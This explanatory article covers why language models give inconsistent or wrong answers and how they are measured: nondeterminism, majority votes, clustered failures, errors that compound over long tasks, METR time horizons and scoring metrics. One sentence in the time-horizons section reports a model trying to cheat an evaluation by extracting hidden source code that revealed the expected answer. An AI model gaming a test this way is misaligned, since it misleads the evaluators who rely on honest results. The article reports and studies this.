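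To measure the effect, the company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference did no harm. The company then rewrote the kernels, the small programs that carry out the calculations on the chip, so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch. With the new kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical.

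Rounding matters more when a model writes a long chain of thought, because an early difference can affect every later step. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that rounding can change a reasoning model's accuracy. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) summarise the effect in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, reporting that accuracy on one mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size.

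Cooper and colleagues also found a much simpler cause. The standard prompt for Llama 3.2 includes the current date, so the model's input changed when a test ran past midnight. The date alone could account for differences on more than a third of the prompts.

### What identical answers cost

Fixing the order of the additions slows the model down, though much less than it did at first. Thinking Machines Lab's improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. SGLang also lets users fix the random numbers used in sampling, so they can repeat a run exactly even at high temperature.

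In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (November 2026) reduced the extra time per token to between 4% and 17%. The software normally chooses among several fast kernels according to the batch, and they found that many of these kernels give consistent results if the choice stays fixed. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a way to limit the extra computation to requests that need consistent results. The server generates tokens quickly, recalculates them in a fixed order, and goes back to the last matching token if the two versions differ.

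Large developers have started to make model results independent of the batch. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes kernels that give the same result wherever a token sits in a batch, for both training and use. But new code can bring batch dependence back. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, checked 83 pieces of released code from AI agents that write kernels and confirmed that 19 gave results that depended on the batch.

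Most users of commercial models can't apply any of these fixes. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *GYROval* (2026), results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic". *M-GATE* (2026) reports that some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of zero.

A repeatable answer can also be repeatably wrong. Xin and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, the set of school word problems behind GSM-Symbolic, at three levels of server load. In the normal mode, the model's text changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33. Accuracy hardly moved, staying between 93.7% and 94.0%. In SGLang's deterministic mode the text never changed, and accuracy was 93.6% at every load. The model must have given the same wrong answers to the same 84 problems each time. (Some of the 84 are probably mistakes in the answer key, since accuracy was above 96% on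 a corrected version of the test.)

Temperature zero can even turn an occasional success into a certain failure, as with the parcel that arrived on Wednesday. In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026), for example, GPT-5.4 at temperature zero got 58.5% right on cases where an edit had changed what a program does, substantially worse than at its default setting. The temperature-zero result comes from a single extra run, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

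### When a majority vote helps

A majority vote runs the model several times and takes the commonest answer. Suppose each run is right with probability p, the runs are independent, and all the wrong runs give the same wrong answer. A vote of five is right when at least three runs are right:

P(vote is right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

At p = 0.9, the three terms are 0.073, 0.328 and 0.590, for a total of 99.1%. At p = 0.4, they are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, for a total of 31.7%. With more runs, the first total rises and the second falls.

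| Chance that one run is right | Vote of 5 | Vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.1% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 15.4% |

Voting removes random slips and makes repeatable failures more certain. Average accuracy can hide both effects. If a model answers half the questions in a test correctly 90% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, its accuracy is 65% on single runs and 65.4% after a majority vote of five. But after voting, nearly all the errors are on the harder half.

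The calculation underestimates the vote's accuracy when the wrong runs disagree with each other. If p is 0.4 and the wrong runs split evenly among three answers, a vote of five runs is right about 51% of the time, with ties broken at random. With enough runs, the right answer will almost always win, because it is the most common answer even though most runs are wrong.

So voting is more likely to work on Gemini's scattered products than on the egg problem, where every wrong run gave the same answer. It would still have failed on the eight runs that Kim and colleagues printed, because the right final answer, 20%, appeared once and a near miss, 19.6%, appeared twice.

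### Failures that gather around one number

Engineers use "five nines" to describe a system that works 99.999% of the time. Kim and colleagues wanted to measure reliability close to that level on questions that models almost always get right. They adapted nine templates from GSM-Symbolic and made about 100,000 questions from each. They tested three small models: gpt-oss-20b with little reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics.

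Each model answered every question between 16 and 40 times. The researchers stored these answers and drew from them at random to simulate votes of different sizes. They counted a question as failed when the vote gave a wrong answer or a tie.

The failures were spread very unevenly. In a problem about a juggler, some fraction of the balls are golf balls and some fraction of the golf balls are blue. The second fraction was 2/7 in 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures, compared with the roughly 3% expected if failures were spread evenly over the 31 possible fractions. In one such failure, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

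Qwen's failures on a problem about sugar and water were similar. In 86% of them, the recipe had exactly one part water. The model tended to add an unnecessary unit conversion, and it wrongly treated a cup as 16 teaspoons instead of 48. With a ratio of 15 to 1 and a total of 736, it answered 360 instead of 690 several times. For Gemini, 81% of the failures on a problem about harvesting fruit involved a field with an area of 35. The model repeatedly calculated 35 × 43 as 1,495, which is 10 too low.

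Even on questions with 2/7, gpt-oss-20b rarely failed. With a vote of 24, it failed on about 0.03% of all the juggling questions. Questions with 2/7 made up one thirty-first of the total and accounted for 82% of the failures, so the model failed on about 1% of those questions. The fraction helps locate failures, but the other numbers in the question must matter as well.

The failure rate with 2/7 was about 25 times the average, so a user whose work often involves sevenths could still find the model much less reliable than its score suggests.

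The number of votes mattered a lot on some problems and very little on others. The table shows the estimated share of questions that failed.

| Model and problem | Vote of 4 | Vote of 8 | Vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sugar and water | 0.295% | 0.074% | 0.020% |
| Qwen, fruit harvest | 0.440% | 0.350% | 0.308% |
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 0.870% | 0.127% | 0.095% |
| Gemini, popcorn | 5.54% | 3.37% | 2.59% |

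Most of Qwen's sugar-and-water failures disappeared with more votes, so they were mainly slips. Its harvest failures mostly remained. Some of the improvement comes from the scoring, because ties count as failures and are more common when there are fewer votes.

Models that look equally good on an ordinary test could differ clearly in their failure rates. On a problem about fish attached to a larger animal, with votes of 16, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of questions, Gemini on 0.033% and Qwen on 0.061%, so all three would score above 99.9%. The order changed on a problem about dice, where Gemini failed least often, on 0.34% of questions, followed by gpt-oss-20b on 2.6% and Qwen on 7.2%. A single reliability figure for each model would hide these differences between problems.

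None of the three is a leading model, and Kim and colleagues say the cost of the experiment kept them from testing larger ones. Nobody seems to have repeated it on the strongest models of late 2026, so we don't know whether those models' rarer failures also cluster on particular numbers.

### Why rare failures are expensive to measure

A model that is 99.9% reliable fails 1,000 times in a million, a hundred times as often as one that is 99.999% reliable. Telling the two apart takes a great many trials.

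If a system fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. That value is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 300 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

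| Reliability to be shown | Failures per million | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | 300 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 100 | 30,000 |
| 99.999% | 10 | 300,000 |

Estimating the failure rate p precisely takes even more trials. When p is small, the standard error ε of an estimate from n trials is about √(p/n), so n is about p/ε². Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error one tenth as large takes about 10 million trials.

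In the five-nines study, some pairs of model and problem produced no failures in a million draws. Kim and colleagues report a failure rate below 0.00053% for these pairs. This bound is 5.3/n instead of 3/n because they used a stricter, two-sided 99% interval. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the draws came from stored answers to about 100,000 questions rather than a million fresh trials.

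The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials resemble the questions people will ask. A model could pass 300,000 questions that contain no sevenths and still fail regularly for a user whose questions do.

### Searching for the failures

Clustering makes measurement cheaper, because researchers can spend most of their trials where failures are common and then correct for having done so. The correction is called importance sampling. Let P(Z) be the probability of question Z in an even draw, and Q(Z) its probability in a draw that favours likely failures. Let f(Z) be 1 if the model fails on Z and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated failure rate from N questions drawn from Q is

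estimate = (1/N) × the sum of f(Z) × P(Z)/Q(Z)

To see how the correction works, suppose a researcher draws 10,000 juggling questions and uses 2/7 in half of them, instead of one in 31. Each failure with 2/7 then counts as (1/31)/(1/2), or about 0.065 of a failure. The other 30 fractions share the remaining half equally, so each has a probability of 1/60, and each failure with one of them counts as (1/31)/(1/60), or about 1.94. If there are 50 failures with 2/7 and one with another fraction, the estimated failure rate is (50 × 0.065 + 1.94)/10,000, or about 0.05%. With an even draw of 10,000 questions, the researcher would have found only about five failures, too few for a precise estimate.

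The researcher first has to discover that 2/7 is a problem. Kim and colleagues used a search called the cross-entropy method, which starts with an even draw and repeats the following steps ten times:

1. Draw a set of questions from the current Q and run the model on them.
2. Keep only the questions that failed, and give each one the weight w = P/Q.
3. For each blank in the template, work out a new probability for each value: the total weight of the failures with that value, divided by the total weight of all the failures.
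4. Move Q a tenth of the way towards these new probabilities, so that a few chance failures don't change it too much.

If no question fails in a round, Q stays as it is. At the end, they mixed some of the even draw back in:

final Q = (1 − λ)Q + λP

λ is the share of the even draw, set at 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. Mixing in the even draw leaves every question with a chance of being picked and limits how much any one failure can count. With λ = 0.1, no weight can exceed 10.

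The search treats each blank separately, so it can learn that 2/7 is risky and that a certain number of balls is risky, but not that they are risky only together. This makes the search less efficient, but the weights still correct the estimate.

The largest saving came from Gemini on the harvest problem. With votes of 16 runs, the method needed 156 times fewer questions than an even draw for an equally precise estimate. The saving was no more than about 17 times for any other pair of model and problem. Across the 17 pairs with enough failures to measure, the median saving was 4.6 times, using each model's largest vote and λ = 0.1. There was no saving for Gemini on the popcorn problem, where failures were common and more evenly spread. These figures count each question once, however many runs go into the vote.

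### The "hot mess" account

A paper partly from Anthropic seems to point the other way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail consistently, as if they were pursuing the wrong goal, or inconsistently, like a person whose life is a mess. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between runs. The paper defines incoherence as variance divided by total error.

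Suppose a model writes a program many times, and a share p of its attempts pass a certain test. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals p. It is therefore only 10% when the model passes in 10% of its attempts, because it almost always fails, and 90% when it passes in 90% of them, because the failures are exceptions.

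Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models at least 30 times on most questions. The tasks included multiple-choice science questions and repairs to real software. Incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The difficulty of those questions doesn't fully explain this, because longer runs on the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

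Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though that last trend was noisy. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number averaged but did not change the bias, much as voting removes random slips but not repeatable failures.

Hägele and colleagues predict that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This extrapolates far beyond the models they studied, which were released by 2025, and they did not investigate what causes the incoherence. Their measure also includes more than random slips. On the multiple-choice tests, they changed the worked examples in the prompt between runs, so some of the variance is sensitivity to the input.

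Kim and colleagues, by contrast, describe failures as "systematic, not random". Much of the disagreement comes from what each group counted. Kim and colleagues looked for clusters after a majority vote had already removed most of the random slips. With fewer votes, the failures were less clustered. On a problem about students' hobbies, Qwen's highest clustering score was 0.47 with 16 votes but 0.23 with four, on a scale where 0 means failures are evenly spread. The tasks also differed, since a school word problem takes a few lines of working and a software repair can take many actions.

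The two findings can also be true of the same error, because clustering is about which inputs a model fails on, while incoherence is about whether its runs on one input agree. When Gemini multiplied 19 by 264, it was easy to predict that it would fail, but hard to predict which wrong number it would write. A user could reasonably send such questions to a calculator, even though the errors look random.

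Newer models also make both kinds of error, sometimes within a single task. In Dai and Fan's letter-counting test, which included models from 2026, the first wrong answer was an isolated slip in 284 of 296 measurements. Repeating the count and taking the most common answer would probably correct most of those slips. This would be much less likely to help past a model's limit, especially if many runs undercount by exactly 100, as Gemini 3.7 Flash often did.

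## How small errors add up in long tasks

An error rate that hardly matters on a single question can ruin a long task, because every step is another chance to go wrong. Suppose a model copies invoice totals into a spreadsheet and gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the chance that the first two are both right is p × p, and the chance that the first three are right is p × p × p. If nobody repairs an error, the chance that all n are right is

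P(no errors) = pⁿ

At p = 99%, a spreadsheet of 100 totals has only a 37% chance of being flawless. At 99.9%, the chance is 90%.

| Chance that one step is right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how long a task can be before the chance of a flawless result drops to some level s:

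number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. On a test of single steps, the second model would score less than one percentage point higher. Sinha and colleagues argue that such tests can make progress seem to be slowing even while the length of tasks that models can complete is growing fast.

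### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong, that errors are independent and that any error spoils the result. Real tasks break all of these assumptions, which can make the model's success rate higher or lower than the formula predicts.

Models can correct errors. A model that writes a program can run it, read the error message and try again. If it makes an error on 1% of steps but corrects 90% of those errors, only 0.1% of steps stay wrong. The chance of completing 100 steps with no remaining errors is then 90%, compared with 37% without corrections.

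Some steps don't affect the result the user needs. If the user needs a figure that depends on only 20 of the 100 invoices, the chance that the figure is right is 0.99²⁰, or 82%.

Errors also cluster. Suppose half the spreadsheets come from clean invoices that the model never misreads, and the other half from faded ones that it reads correctly 98% of the time. Average accuracy is still 99%, but 57% of the spreadsheets would be flawless instead of 37%, because all the errors fall in the faded half.

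An early error can make later ones more likely. A model that misreads the currency of the first invoice may then convert all the others wrongly. The first mistake already rules out a flawless spreadsheet, but the later ones make the damage larger and harder to repair.

A model may also fail on long tasks because it reaches a limit. If the error rate is constant, a task must become about seven times longer for the success rate to fall from 80% to 20%. In Dai and Fan's letter-counting test, the success rate typically fell that far when the task grew by only about a tenth of the model's capacity. Accumulated small errors can't explain such a sudden drop.

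### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested how models carry out a long task when given the plan and all the facts. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "chair" is 12 and "river" is −30, and the first two turns name them in that order, the correct totals are 12 and then −18.

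In a test of seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models without a chain of thought, all but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate would produce that result only if the model got at most about 95.5% of turns right, which is clearly below its first-turn accuracy.

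Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as right if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the fall came from new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward.

To find the cause, they replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. When all the earlier answers were right, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further when more of the earlier answers were wrong. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were all right, but their accuracy also fell when some were wrong.

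Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to predict likely text, and a record full of mistakes is more likely to continue with another mistake. A model that has made one mistake may therefore be a poor choice to finish the task. Self-conditioning can't explain why error-free runs were so short, because it begins only after the first error.

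The accuracy of Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed steady at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their chains of thought did not refer back to those answers. In models without reasoning, earlier errors lowered later accuracy. Deleting the earlier turns from the prompt helped, but telling the models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

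Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without a chain of thought, even the largest models could not add more than six numbers at once with 80% accuracy. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, Grok 4 could add 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,750 steps, and Gemini's to one in 540. These rates are rough because a model can add the numbers in groups instead of keeping a running total. All four models now have successors.

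### Editing documents and undoing the edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests tasks closer to office work than keeping a running total. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. It has 310 sets of materials, each with a real document of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten possible edits, and some related files that the edits don't require.

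Every edit comes with an instruction that reverses it. For example, the model splits a non-profit organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the final ledger will match the original, so the researchers don't need an answer key for the edited version.

The main test chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits in total. Each edit took place in a new session, so an earlier error could affect later edits only through the document. The researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each field. The one for recipes ignores a change from 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg but lowers the score a lot for a change to 800 g.

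All 19 models damaged the documents. The table shows how much of the content some of them preserved, in percent.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

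The best three models lost an average of 25%, and the average loss across all 19 was 50%. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20, so a short test would have missed some of the differences between models.

The best three models preserved an average of 95% of the content after two edits, 82% after ten and 75% after 20. If they had lost the same proportion on every edit, the loss per edit would be 1 − 0.75^(1/20), or about 1.4%, and they would have preserved 97% after two edits and 87% after ten. They therefore lost content faster at first and more slowly later. In a test of 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7% and was still falling at the end.

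Most of the damage came from large single losses, which the averages don't show. Laban and colleagues counted a round trip as a critical failure if the document lost at least ten points. These failures caused about 80% of the total loss, while on many other round trips the models preserved the document almost perfectly. By the end, 55% of GPT-5.4's documents and 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's had at least one critical failure. A user of either model would therefore get some documents back nearly intact and others badly damaged, and few that had lost exactly a quarter.

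The critical failures were also unevenly spread. GPT-5.4 had one on 13.9% of first round trips. If every later round trip had carried the same independent risk, 78% of its documents would have had a critical failure by the end, but only 55% did. Some documents and edits must be much riskier than others, as with the faded invoices.

How much content the models preserved depended heavily on the field. Python code was the only one of the 52 fields in which most models preserved at least 98% of the content, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in 11. Edits that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting and merging, were harder than local changes. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of documents with 1,000 tokens but 60% of those with 10,000. Removing unneeded files raised GPT-5.4's score on the main test from 71.5% to 77.8%.

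Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest models mostly changed it. Changes are probably harder to notice, because a missing section makes a ledger shorter but a wrong amount looks like any other.

Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models tools for reading and writing files and running code. All four did worse, by an average of six points. They processed two to five times as much input, and they usually rewrote files by hand instead of editing them with a program. GPT-5.4, which used code most often, lost only three points.

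After the paper attracted a lot of attention, the researchers published a clarification in May 2026, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026). It reports a loss of 19% to 34% over 20 rounds for strong models, and under 1% for Python. The 19% to 34% range matches the paper's results for its best five models, so the clarification doesn't revise the original findings. Microsoft adds that the tool setup was simplified, and that production systems can reduce the damage by checking their work. That is plausible, but the clarification includes no measurements of how much such checks help.

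According to the clarification, the score also does not measure whether a model completed the edits properly. In the ledger example, a model could file a train ticket under office supplies, and merging the files would hide the mistake. The test can therefore miss errors that a user would care about, even though it is harsher than ordinary use because it allows no human checks along the way.

The newest models tested date from March 2026, and the leading companies have released stronger ones since. GPT-5.4 scored nearly five times as high as GPT-4o, a model 16 months older, so today's models may score much higher than those tested.

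### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

Most real projects don't divide into a fixed number of steps. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which METR expects it to succeed 50% and 80% of the time. METR estimates both by fitting a curve to results on more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, as described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

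If models made errors at a constant rate per minute of human work, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon, because ln(0.5) / ln(0.8) is 3.1. The ratio was higher for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5.

Tasks that take people the same amount of time are not equally hard for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks and failed on every run for another third. Its results varied between runs only on the rest. So a 50% horizon doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on each task of that length, and retrying a failed task will often not help.

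The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI systems. Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in the 2-to-30-minute range, so a small change in the success rate would move the horizon a long way.

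Time horizons have since grown a lot. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), includes much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

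The one-week figure is presumably for 50% success, METR's usual headline measure. If so, and if a week is 40 hours, a constant error rate would give a horizon of about 13 hours at 80% success and 35 minutes at 99%. The wider gap for GPT-5 suggests that even these estimates may be too long. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

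The horizons are quite uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, although the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons also depend on what counts as success. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how the evaluation treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

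Horizons measured on well-defined tasks may not apply to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published for work inside the companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new tests of AI. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

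### Correcting errors at every step

The formula for a flawless task also suggests a remedy, catching each error before the next step builds on it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models usually succeeded with five or six discs but almost always failed with more.

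The MAKER system prompts the model for only one move at a time. Each prompt gives the current position and the instructions for that step, but leaves out the long record of earlier moves, which might confuse the model. MAKER repeats the step, counting each answer as a vote, until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. It also discards answers in the wrong format, because a model that gets the format wrong may have reasoned badly too.

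Suppose each run is right with probability p and, as the worst case, all the wrong runs agree with each other. The chance that the right answer wins is

P(right answer wins) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The table applies this to p = 99% and the full 1,048,575 moves.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move at each step | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
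| 2 | about 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Requiring a lead of four votes takes only slightly more than four runs per step on average, so about four times as much work raises the chance of completing the task correctly from almost zero to nearly 100%. Voting on complete solutions would not work, because practically none would be correct if each move had a 99% chance of being right. MAKER solved the 20-disc puzzle without an error, using fairly small, non-reasoning models.

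Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can also solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether a system of models could carry out a very long task, and the result shows that a model's own error rate doesn't set a fixed limit on how long a task the system can complete. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) similarly finds, in theory, that small subtasks with cross-checks can keep errors close to zero. Its model does not cover agents that debate one another, because their messages can be both persuasive and wrong.

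MAKER's method depends on conditions that many tasks don't meet. The right answer must be the most likely one at every step. Otherwise, voting makes the error more certain, as it does with other repeatable failures. Someone also has to divide the task into steps beforehand, which is easy for a puzzle with a known solution but much harder for an edit that reorganises a whole document, a kind of edit that models did badly on in DELEGATE-52.

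The votes must also be comparable. Identical moves are easy to match, but two good summaries of a contract will rarely be the same word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another language model could check whether two answers mean the same thing, though it might count a near miss as a match.

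## Scoring answers that are almost right

Anyone who scores a model's work has to decide how to treat an answer that is 98% right. They might count it as a near success, since little remains to fix, or as a failure, since it is still wrong. The decision can change which of two models looks better and how quickly models seem to improve.

Suppose a model has to decode a 50-word message, which should read:

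> The engineers have finished their report on the old bridge. The bridge is not safe for lorries, so please tell every driver before the morning shift. We will begin painting the railings on Monday, when the weather should be dry. The report is in the office for anyone who wants it.

Two faulty decodings each have 49 of the 50 words right. One has "now" instead of "not", so the drivers hear that the bridge is safe. The other has "start" instead of "begin", which makes no difference to them.

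Suppose a model also has to write out a payment order:

> Please pay 1,480 euros to Hill Road Garage on Friday for repairs to the van and two new front tyres.

It writes 7,480 instead of 1,480, which would overpay the garage by 6,000 euros.

The table scores these three errors in several ways. The rubric gives one mark for each of five facts in the message, and one for each of four details in the payment order (payee, amount, date and reason). Severity runs from 0 (no harm) to 3 (danger to life).

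| Score | "now" for "not" | "start" for "begin" | 7,480 for 1,480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit distance (characters) | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Edit similarity | 99.6% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Word error rate | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Rubric marks | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 4 |
| Severity | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The more severe these errors are, the higher they score on edit similarity. The highest score goes to a text that could send a lorry onto an unsafe bridge, and the lowest to one that is harmless.

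### What each score measures

Exact match gives an answer 1 if it is identical to the reference answer and 0 otherwise, so it treats all three errors alike. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as useful for multiple-choice questions and for short, unambiguous answers. On open questions, exact match rejects right answers in unexpected wording. Adding more accepted answers helps, but nobody can list them all. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports on 624 answers that a language model marked against reference answers. The model wrongly accepted five and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete.

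Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) sets out the usual calculation. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of the answer and the first j characters of the right text. Then

D(i, j) = the smallest of D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1 and D(i − 1, j − 1) + c

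where c is 0 if the two latest characters match and 1 if they don't. The three options correspond to deleting a character, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one. Because the method allows for shifts, "cart" is only one edit from "cat", although a comparison position by position would find two differences.

Edit similarity is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. The message has 273 characters, so replacing "not" with "now" gives a similarity of 1 − 1/273, or 99.6%. The result depends on the unit used to measure distance. A traveller who is given 09:20 instead of 08:55 is off by one train on the list, but three of the five characters are wrong. McCammon measures distance in sentences, with a category for answers that are off by one sentence.

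Word error rate applies the same idea to words, and speech researchers use it to score automatic transcripts:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in the right text

As *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) points out, every error counts equally, so "now" and "start" both score 1/50. The wrong payment scores worse only because the payment order is shorter.

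Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, tested whether such scores reflect harm. They collected 298 faulty transcripts of patients' speech from real and mock medical consultations. Two clinicians judged whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition and, if so, whether the clinical impact was minimal or significant. Most of the scores differed little between harmless transcripts and dangerous ones. Changing "there is some extra bleeding" to "there isn't", for example, hardly affects the word error rate. Scores that compare meanings did better than those that compare words or characters, but none was reliable.

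Severity weighting counts each error according to the harm it could do. Ellis and colleagues used it to tune the instructions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that labelled the transcripts in place of the clinicians. They set a heavy penalty for calling a significant error harmless. On 50 test cases, the model matched the clinicians' final labels 90% of the time. The clinicians' own first judgments matched those labels 94% and 80% of the time. But severity is partly a matter of opinion. The clinicians agreed on only 79% of the 298 cases before they discussed their differences.

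A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the output. It accepts any code that produces the right output, but it covers only the cases somebody thought of, so a program that used the cashier's greedy method could pass. Tests can also fail sound programs. Fetanat (2026) found in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* that one popular set of Python problems leaves out the function names that its tests call. With the names added, the share of problems that a small model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 12% to 79%.

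A rubric divides a task into parts and gives marks for each, which shows where an answer went wrong and allows for harmless rewording. But unless someone weights the marks, every part counts equally, so the message about the unsafe bridge gets 80% despite getting the most important part wrong.

### Two scores, two rankings

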